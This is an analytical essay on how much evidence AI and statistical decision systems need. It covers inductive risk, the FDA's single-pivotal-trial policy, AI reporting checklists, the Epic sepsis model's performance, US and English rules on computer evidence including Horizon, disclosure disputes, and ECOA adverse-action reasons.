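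The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so a scientist who does not know how people will use a result cannot choose the right threshold for accepting it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. This is not very convincing, because someone can be 90% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. Heather Douglas made a better objection in 2000, arguing that scientists make risky choices before they have any probability to report. In studies of the pollutant dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat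 livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. Scientists can report some of these choices, but a large study involves too many to report them all to the people who will act on the result.

An AI system that gives a caseworker a probability and leaves the decision to the caseworker has the role that Jeffrey wanted for scientists. If the system instead outputs "undeclared partner" and the agency stops the payment, it has in effect accepted the hypothesis, and whoever set its cut-off has decided how much a mistake about Mrs Hale matters. Jeffrey's arrangement also needs calibrated probabilities, and her score of 0.91 is not calibrated.

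Douglas's objection applies even to a well-calibrated score, because developers must decide which past cases to count as fraud. A model trained on Michigan's fraud findings before the state reviewed them would have learned from about 44,000 that the state later reversed. Its scores might have accurately predicted the agency's findings but not actual fraud.

### The "substantial evidence" test for drugs

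US drug law turns these ideas into a rule. In 1962, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to require "substantial evidence" that drugs work, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. The same phrase sets a much lower standard when US courts review an agency's findings of fact, where it requires only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

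FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the statutory definition of substantial evidence. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts and must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have its claimed effect. The definition has no p-value threshold, but FDA regulations describe the features of a good study, including a suitable comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatments, measures against bias and a reliable way of measuring results. These features help rule out other explanations for a patient's recovery, such as the disease going away by itself.

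A study with a rigorous design can still fail to provide substantial evidence. The FDA gives the example of a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in which so many participants drop out that the missing data could have biased the result. Even with substantial evidence, the FDA must decide that the drug is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks before approving it.

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. According to *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023), each trial usually has to be significant at a one-sided level of 0.025, so an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0625%.

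### One pivotal trial or two

Since 1997 the law has also allowed the FDA to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease. Companies often used this option well before 2026. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, the main trial meant to show that a drug works. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

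In February 2026, two senior FDA officials made one pivotal trial the agency's default for drug approval. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept that a second trial makes the FDA much less likely to approve an inert substance. But they argue that companies now know more about the substances they test, because they usually understand how a drug acts in the body and can measure its intermediate effects. They also point out that a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, and that two badly designed trials can both give the wrong answer.

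Their argument depends on how likely it was, before the trial, that the drug would work. The table assumes that each trial has a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug and a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective one.

| Probability before any pivotal trial | After one successful trial | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42% | 96% |
| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

The second trial adds little if the drug had an even chance of working before testing. But a drug that was very unlikely to work is still more likely to be useless than effective after one successful trial. A second trial also costs money, and requiring both trials to succeed would reject 19% of effective drugs instead of 10%.

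The FDA's revised draft guidance, issued in June 2026, takes account of this. Under the draft, the FDA generally expects a single trial either to be "highly persuasive" itself or to come with strong confirmatory evidence. If a drug's prior probability of working is low, the usual 0.025 level may be too lenient. For a serious disease without good treatments, the FDA may accept a weaker result after weighing the consequences of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a good one. This is very close to Rudner's argument, although the draft does not quantify how much worse one error is than the other.

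Companies' incentives are another reason to set a stricter threshold for a single trial. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) links approval thresholds to companies' expected profits. Suppose a company has an ineffective drug that would earn $10 billion if approved. With two trials, its 0.0625% chance of approval is worth about $6 million on average, much less than the trials cost. With one trial at the 0.025 level, the chance of approval would be worth $250 million. The paper concludes that the two-trial rule is stricter than necessary for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion, but it also describes single-trial approvals as usually requiring a p-value of around 0.005. At that level, the chance would be worth about $25 million, less than even a cheap pivotal trial costs.

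A second trial is most useful if it differs from the first. The FDA notes that two identical trials are more likely than two different ones to share a hidden flaw. It may recommend another trial if the first did not represent the people who will take the drug, though a company can propose a better single trial instead.

As of early December 2026, the FDA's announced default is one trial with confirmatory evidence, but the guidance is still a draft. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* notes that the agency changed its practice, not the law, and that the comment period ended on September 22. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the draft may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify requiring a second trial.

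The policy's future is uncertain partly because of how it began. Former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Makary resigned as commissioner in May. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, promised to return to conventional ways of announcing policy (BioCentury, 2026, *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements*). That promise does not by itself undo the one-trial policy, because the June draft is a conventional document. Diamantas has since resigned, and Sara Brenner will take over (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

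European regulators are more cautious. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if they are "exceptionally compelling" and their statistical evidence is considerably stronger than p < 0.05. In September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader.

### What the AI reporting guidelines require

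The FDA can demand a company's trial data, but most people who want to judge an AI system have only a published study. Reporting guidelines list what such a study should include. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the 2021 plan for one of these guidelines, warned that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidelines, which made the studies hard to judge and compare.

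| Guideline | Kind of study |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or testing a model that predicts a patient's condition or future health |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trials of treatments or care that involve AI |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Measuring how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition |
| REFORMS (2024) | Research in any field that uses machine learning to support scientific claims |

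TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items. Several would be just as useful for judging a benefits-fraud model:

- Authors must explain how they chose the number of people in the study and justify that it was sufficient.
- They must say how they handled missing data, and how users should deal with poor or missing inputs once the model is in use. An agency could use this to find out what the software does when it has no tenancy record.
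- They must say whether the model outputs a probability or a category, and explain how they chose any cut-off. This reveals who made the decision about inductive risk.
- They must identify differences between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, such as different settings or definitions of the outcome.
- They must report performance with a measure of uncertainty, including for important subgroups.

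CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, they include the algorithm's version, the handling of input data, the interaction between people and the AI, and an analysis of errors. The version matters because a trial's results may not apply to later versions of the software. Interaction matters because a trial measures the combined performance of the software and its users, so a hospital where doctors use it differently may get different results.

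STARD-AI builds on STARD 2015, which requires a table comparing the test's results with the true diagnoses. Readers can use this table to calculate the false positive rate and the likelihood ratio, which they can't get from a single accuracy figure. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists the main additions in STARD-AI, including the source, labelling and preparation of the data, external evaluation, and fairness. The item on labelling addresses Douglas's problem of the liver slides, since a system's measured accuracy depends on who decided the correct answers and how.

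REFORMS, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, covers science outside medicine as well and contains 32 questions. Some of the most important concern leakage, which occurs when a model is developed with information that it would not have in real use. For example, a fraud model might use the date an investigator opened a file. It would appear very accurate on old cases, but a new claim would not have that date yet. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2023 that leakage had affected at least 294 papers in 17 fields.

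### Compliance, and what a checklist cannot settle

Published studies often leave out what the guidelines require. A 2022 review by Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues covered 152 studies of medical prediction models built with machine learning and found that the typical study reported only about 39% of the items in TRIPOD, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many studies testing AI systems for children's lung sounds did not report enough data to reconstruct the table that STARD 2015 requires.

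Randomized trials have better reporting. Alexander Martindale and colleagues examined 65 randomized trials of AI and reported in 2024 that the typical trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items they checked. But trials often omitted the algorithm's version and whether others could access the system or its code. These omissions are serious because a buyer may be unable to tell whether the trial tested the product now on sale.

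A paper's statement that it followed a reporting guideline is not reliable evidence that it did. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis*, a 2022 study, reports following the STARD-AI guidelines, but the final guideline appeared about three years later. STARD-AI's length may also make it hard to follow in practice, according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, which notes that the guideline's effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

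A study can comply fully with a reporting checklist and still not provide enough evidence. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* includes a STARD-AI compliance statement and reports that the study had 25 patients with each of two cancers. Suppose a tool correctly identified 23 of 25 patients with one cancer, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, would run from about 75% to 98%. If the tool correctly identified 2,300 of 2,500 patients, also 92%, the interval would run from about 91% to 93%. Both studies could satisfy the same checklist, but a hospital that needs a tool to catch at least 90% of cancers could rely only on the larger one.

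Compliance scores have the same limitation. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* gave each item one point if a study reported it and zero if not, so a study that reports a major weakness gets the same point as one that reports avoiding it. Separate tools such as PROBAST+AI help reviewers judge the risk of bias, as *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* explains. These tools can show that a result is untrustworthy, but they do not determine how accurate a system must be for a particular use.

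The case for checklists is that they give readers the information they need to apply another standard. A reader who knows the number of patients, the cut-off and the errors can calculate a likelihood ratio and weigh it against the consequences of a mistake. If a paper omits those facts, the reader cannot tell whether the evidence is sufficient under any standard.

### The Epic sepsis model

One hospital system's experience with a sepsis model shows why test results need this kind of scrutiny. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but there was little independent evidence of the model's performance.

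In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of the stays. At the cut-off the researchers examined, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom the model flagged | 33% |
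| Patients without sepsis whom it flagged | 17% |
| Flags that were correct | 12% |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. An alert had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning the cut-off could have caught more cases or reduced false alarms, but not both, because it would not change how the model ranks patients. A fairer objection is that Wong and colleagues studied only one hospital system and may have defined sepsis differently from Epic. But other hospitals would face the same problem if their patients or definitions differed from those in Epic's tests.

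Later research supported the concern that the model's performance might not transfer between hospitals. Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested it at nine hospitals in one network and reported in 2023 that its AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Good results at one hospital would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's performance at another, even in the same network.

Another problem was that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their suspicions. A test that includes later predictions can make a model look accurate even if doctors learn nothing new from it.

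Epic released a revised version in 2022 that no longer relied on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The published results for the original model therefore do not apply to the current one. Local training may help with differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a somewhat different model that needs its own test results.

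## Proving that an AI system is reliable

Wong and colleagues could test Epic's sepsis model on thousands of hospital stays. But someone who disputes a program's output in court usually has only their own case, while the developer or the opposing party holds the records that would show how often the program is wrong. The rules of evidence determine which side has to prove that the program is reliable or unreliable.

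### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. Before the jury hears an expert, the party offering the testimony must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
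4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from 2023. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh instead of excluding testimony that failed them.

The second condition mostly concerns case evidence, the third concerns system evidence, and the fourth connects the two. An expert could have Mrs Hale's complete file and a well-tested fraud model and still fail the fourth condition if nobody had tested the model on claims like hers.

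Courts judge whether a method is reliable using a list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The list is flexible, and the Court set no maximum error rate. Some state courts consider only general acceptance, under the *Frye* test.

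Judges already apply such tests to experts who rely on AI. Papers for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describe two cases. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York court rejected the damages calculations of an expert who had checked them with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot. The expert could not recall the prompt or name Copilot's sources, and when the court entered the same prompt repeatedly, Copilot gave a different figure each time. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert who could not explain how one patent-scoring tool reached its scores. The expert understood a second tool but had weighted its inputs equally, with no reason to think that inputs such as the number of inventors reflected a patent's value.

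### Error rates that differ between groups

*Daubert* treats a method as if it had one error rate, but software can have very different error rates for different people. Suppose a face-matching tool correctly identifies 90% of the people it should, and a laboratory also tests it on 10,000 people it should not match.

| | People tested | False matches | False match rate | Likelihood ratio of a match |
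|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 90 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 9 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9% | 47 |

An expert can truthfully tell the court that the false match rate is 1.9%, even though a match to someone in group B is only about a fifth as strong as that figure implies. The natural ground for objecting is the fourth condition of Rule 702, because it concerns the particular case. The party offering the match should have to give the rate for people like the defendant, measured with the software version and cut-off used for the match.

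There may not be enough data to estimate the false match rate for people like the defendant. If the laboratory tested only 40 people from group B and found no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Deciding who counts as "like the defendant" also raises the reference class problem again.

The makeup of the database also matters. In a lawsuit described by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, police obtained a facial recognition match from a database made up largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. The officers had no training in the software, and the judge allowed a claim against the department for failing to train them. A low error rate in a test on the general population would not have addressed the complaint about that database.

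### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might avoid it by offering a program's output without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin, in which no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It published a first draft in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026 after two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

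| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" output, except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Reliability test | The four conditions of Rule 702 | The same four conditions |
| Expert to explain the system | Not required | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not required | Required |

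Both drafts apply only when no expert testifies and the output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The main argument for the rule is consistency. If an expert who relies on AI must prove that it is reliable, a party that offers AI output without an expert should have to prove it too. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association consider this a current problem, especially in criminal cases.

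The Department of Justice disagrees because it thinks Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and the new rule addresses speculative future needs (Maya Williams, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Bar Association also calls the rule redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). This objection works for experts who use AI, as in *Jackson*, but is less convincing when the only witness is a technician who pressed a button. Furman says Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" there.

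*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, raises another objection, that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. The rule's first draft did seem to let a party prove a case without an expert whom the other side could cross-examine, although the committee wrote in its draft note that this was not the purpose. The committee also suggested in the note that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable, or unreliable, just because a machine produced it. The revised draft goes further by ordinarily requiring an expert.

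That requirement has a drawback, because it applies to defendants too. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI accounting analysis that contradicts the government's theory. A defendant who cannot afford an expert might have to do without the analysis.

The rule's scope is harder to settle. WLF (2026) points out that any computer printout is literally "machine-generated". The revised draft instead defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. This definition is still broad and would arguably cover Michigan's MiDAS, although that software only followed fixed rules.

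No version of Rule 707 is in force. In June 2026, the committee that supervises the drafting of federal court rules took no action on it and sent it back for further study (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The Advisory Committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). In the autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. A revived rule could not take effect before mid-2029, on the timetable in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

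Bellin looks to the hearsay rule for a solution, but the committee thinks the rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Ontario is proceeding with its own rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases, and Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

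### The English presumption and the Horizon prosecutions

Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before then, the party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement because it thought that it was impractical for complex systems and that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the requirement without replacing it, which left an older presumption that mechanical instruments work.

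Formally, the presumption shifts only the burden of production. Once a defendant brings evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. But a defendant may be unable to get that evidence, as happened to the people who ran Post Office branches.

Those branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases that the Post Office brought itself. Sub-postmasters could see their own accounts, but not Fujitsu's records of known bugs. Seema Misra asked for more disclosure about Horizon, but judges refused, and in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000.

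In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the system as a real loss and expecting the accused to prove otherwise. The presumption contributed to the convictions, but so did the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

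Even if a computer usually works, a court cannot infer that it was right in the cases that reach court, because prosecutors see the accounts with shortfalls and not the thousands that balanced. Suppose 12,000 branches close their accounts every month, and software creates a false shortfall once in every 1,000 accounts. That makes 144 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 300, about a third of all shortfalls are software errors, even though the software is right 99.9% of the time.

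Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024 but left the presumption in place. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had proposed in 2020 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its operator manages them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the law. The ministry suggested excluding from any change material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

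Rule 707 might not have helped the sub-postmasters. A branch balance does not look like an expert's opinion, and Horizon was not obviously making a prediction, recommendation or decision. A rule aimed at AI could fail to cover ordinary software whose output people mistake for fact.

### Proof privatization

Misra's problem also arises in lawsuits over AI, where claimants may need evidence to get the disclosure that would provide it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* calls this "proof privatization", because a private party controls the proof and can demand a justification for sharing it.

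The researchers began with cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations between cases and used AI-assisted legal search tools. They included older disputes over automated systems because few AI lawsuits have reached final judgment. This is a reasonable way to find the arguments that companies use, but it cannot show how often claimants fail, because many disputes over access never appear in published opinions.

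However, the researchers looked at every case they could find involving TrueAllele, the DNA software used against Martell Chubbs. Defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

The researchers propose a test in three steps for deciding such requests.

1. The judge compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
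2. The judge compares the benefit of the requested access with its risk to the company. The ratio must be at least as high as for a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim:

   requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

3. The company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing. The substitute must serve the claimant's purpose equally well, and its ratio must not be lower. A company that puts secrecy above everything could instead let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from the missing evidence.

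In a hiring discrimination case, the baseline might be to let the claimant run applications through the employer's ranking system, with the instructions the employer gave it. The claimant could then check whether the system reproduces the imbalance in hiring.

The test's best feature is that it gives claimants some access from the start, without making them first prove what is wrong inside the system. But its first step is still partly circular, because a judge must predict what the claimant could prove with material that neither of them has seen.

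The second step can also reject useful requests. Suppose the baseline access is worth 10 to the claimant and carries a risk of 0.1, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 100. Source code that is worth 1,000 and carries a risk of 50 has a ratio of 20, so the request fails although its benefit is far greater than its risk. A safer baseline therefore makes further access harder to get. A court could avoid this by asking whether the additional benefit justifies the additional risk.

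### The Chinook cases

A company or agency can also resist disclosure by arguing that software did not make the decision. Canadian immigration officers use Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet. It can show a risk indicator from another system, and it offers ready-made reasons for refusing a visa.

In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), an applicant challenged a refusal and sought records of how the officer had used the Chinook software. The government said that Chinook only displayed information. The court did not grant access to the spreadsheets, which officials deleted daily. It considered the officer's working notes and the risk indicator irrelevant; no risk indicator had been assigned to this applicant. The court concluded that the software had not restricted the officer's judgment.

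The applicant's lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, questioned whether an officer who sees a truncated row of evidence is really deciding the application. Without the spreadsheet, the court could not compare what the officer saw with what the applicant had submitted. The deletion policy therefore made it harder to test the claim that Chinook only displayed information.

Moayyed raised a problem with the phrase "insufficient evidence" in a comment on another Chinook case, *Jahanian v. Canada*. An officer who doubts that an applicant is telling the truth must raise those doubts with the applicant, but can refuse without doing so if the stated reason is insufficient evidence. Moayyed argues that Chinook's standard reasons have replaced the language of credibility with that of sufficiency, so applicants may lose the chance to respond. This is one lawyer's observation rather than a count of decisions,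 but an agency could check it by comparing refusal letters from before and after it introduced the software.

### Trade secrecy and its limits

Developers have good reasons to resist disclosure. A competitor who obtained their code or training data could copy years of work, and usage logs may contain other people's private conversations. The number of requests can also be a burden. In *The New York Times Co. v. Microsoft Corp.*, a copyright case, OpenAI objected to answering nearly 500 million requests for admission. If any allegation were enough to obtain a company's files, people could sue just to impose that burden or learn the company's secrets.

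Developers also argue that a description of the method is enough. In Chubbs's case, a California appeals court accepted this argument, citing TrueAllele's patents, published articles and validation studies. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure. It noted that TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies cited by the side opposing disclosure.

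The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, another DNA program based on the same general method. After a judge in an earlier case ordered its code disclosed, an audit found that the program left out some weakly informative genetic data. The published method did not mention this omission, which could overstate the evidence of guilt. A description of a method therefore cannot prove that the software carries it out properly.

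Source code alone does not give an error rate. In a lawsuit over software that rated Houston's teachers, the teachers' expert received part of the code and still could not reproduce the scores. The teachers had also requested all students' test data, which they needed to check the calculations. In many disputes, being able to run the program on cases with known answers would be more useful than seeing its code, and less risky for the developer.

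Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a system, but a weaker reason to stop an opposing expert from examining it under a court order that forbids sharing it. The argument is weakest when the party relying on the system's output is also the one that wants to keep the system secret. Under Rule 702, that party must prove the output is reliable, so the judge can exclude it if the party won't provide the means to test the system. A claimant suing an AI company lacks this protection, because the company can win by leaving the claimant without proof.

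### Careful process without measured error rates

Courts also make rules for lawyers who use AI to write legal documents. *From Process to Evidence* (James Williams, 2026) examined the rules and guidance for New York's courts. Since June 2026, the state's judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone using AI, including people without lawyers, to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", review the document carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

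To decide how much to check, a user needs to know how often a tool makes each kind of mistake, how serious the mistake is, and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, finds that almost nobody has measured these things for the documents that lawyers produce. Courts and bar associations instead call for training, written policies, small trials and human review. They even tell legal aid organizations, which have little money or technical expertise, to measure error rates themselves.

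A written process can still fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing invented material anyway. Citation-checking software may not solve the problem. Williams cites a 2026 test in which the tool that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

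Careful review can be enough to catch some mistakes. A lawyer who looks up every case cited in a document will find out whether each one exists, whatever the AI tool's error rate. Review is much less effective at catching omissions, because nothing in the document points to a missing precedent. To find one, the lawyer would have to repeat the research, which removes much of the reason for using the tool.

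Lawyers can measure how well software finds the documents relevant to a lawsuit in a large collection. They label a sample by hand and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted this method for over a decade. Williams argues that the method does not carry over to AI-written documents, because each is unique and experts may disagree about what a correct one would contain. This argument is too broad, because experts could give a tool 500 research questions with agreed controlling precedents and count how many it misses. The result would not prove that a particular document is complete, but a lawyer could use it to decide whether to repeat the research.

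## The duty to give reasons for denying credit

People whom a US lender turns down can get an explanation without going to court, whereas defendants who want to see how TrueAllele works must persuade a judge to order disclosure. Congress created the duty to give reasons for denying credit in 1976, long before lenders used machine learning, and lenders have had decades to work out what counts as a reason.

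### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to explain denials. The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments hoped explanations would discourage discrimination and show rejected applicants where their credit was weak, so that they could correct mistakes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that denies a complete application must tell the applicant within 30 days. This adverse action notice must either state the reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. The lender must also send this notice if it worsens the terms of an existing account. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot say only that the applicant fell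 short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, fills in the rule:

- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender must name a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The example is "age of automobile".
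- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
- If the applicant passes a scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If the score falls in a grey area and the employee then refuses, they must come from both.

The fourth point makes the duty weaker than it first appears. An applicant who is given "length of residence" as a reason cannot tell from it whether another year at the same address would have been enough. That reason is not much more informative than the "change in your household" in Mrs Hale's letter.

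Regulation B also covers applications that lack sufficient data the applicant could supply. The lender may deny such an application as incomplete or send a notice that lists what it needs, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will otherwise stop considering the application. But if the lender had enough data to decide anyway, it must give its actual reasons for a denial and cannot cite the missing information. An applicant who does not answer the notice is no longer considered for the loan, whereas Michigan's software treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. The regulation does not define how much data is sufficient, so each lender sets its own standard.

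A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender relies on a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve, the notice must then name the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and mention the right to a free copy of the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA, according to the CFPB commentary. For example, a lender might accept an applicant's credit score but refuse the loan because of low income.

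### Calculating reasons from a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose Ms Keller applies for a credit card. The lender gives her 10 points for credit use (the share of her available credit that she has borrowed), 20 for the length of her credit history, and 15 for recent inquiries (how often lenders have recently checked her credit report). Her total is 45, and the lender requires 70.

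She has the fewest points for credit use, but the factors have different scales, so the lender has to compare her points for each factor with a benchmark. The main reason for the denial is the factor on which she falls furthest below the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Benchmark points: use, history, inquiries | Her shortfall: use, history, inquiries | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible | 40, 60, 25 | 30, 40, 10 | History |
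| Average approved applicant | 35, 28, 22 | 25, 8, 7 | Credit use |
| Average applicant at or just above the pass mark | 24, 28, 19 | 14, 8, 4 | Credit use |
| Average of all applicants | 27, 26, 19 | 17, 6, 4 | Credit use |

The choice matters to Ms Keller because she may be able to pay down her cards within months, but she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting.

The maximum is a poor benchmark. Even the average approved applicant is 32 points below it for history and only 5 below it for credit use, so a lender using the maximum would tell many people that their history was too short. The CFPB commentary lists the last two benchmarks in the table as acceptable and allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. Comparing Ms Keller with the average approved applicant gives the same main reason as those two benchmarks, but comparing her with the maximum gives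 a different one, so a lender that used the maximum would have trouble defending its notice.

The two named methods can also produce different results. Suppose a second applicant has 15 points for credit use, 18 for history and 19 for inquiries. Compared with people at or just above the pass mark, this applicant's largest shortfall is in history, by 10 points to 9. Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is in credit use, by 12 points to 8. The commentary allows both methods, so two lenders with identical scorecards and customers could lawfully give this applicant different main reasons.

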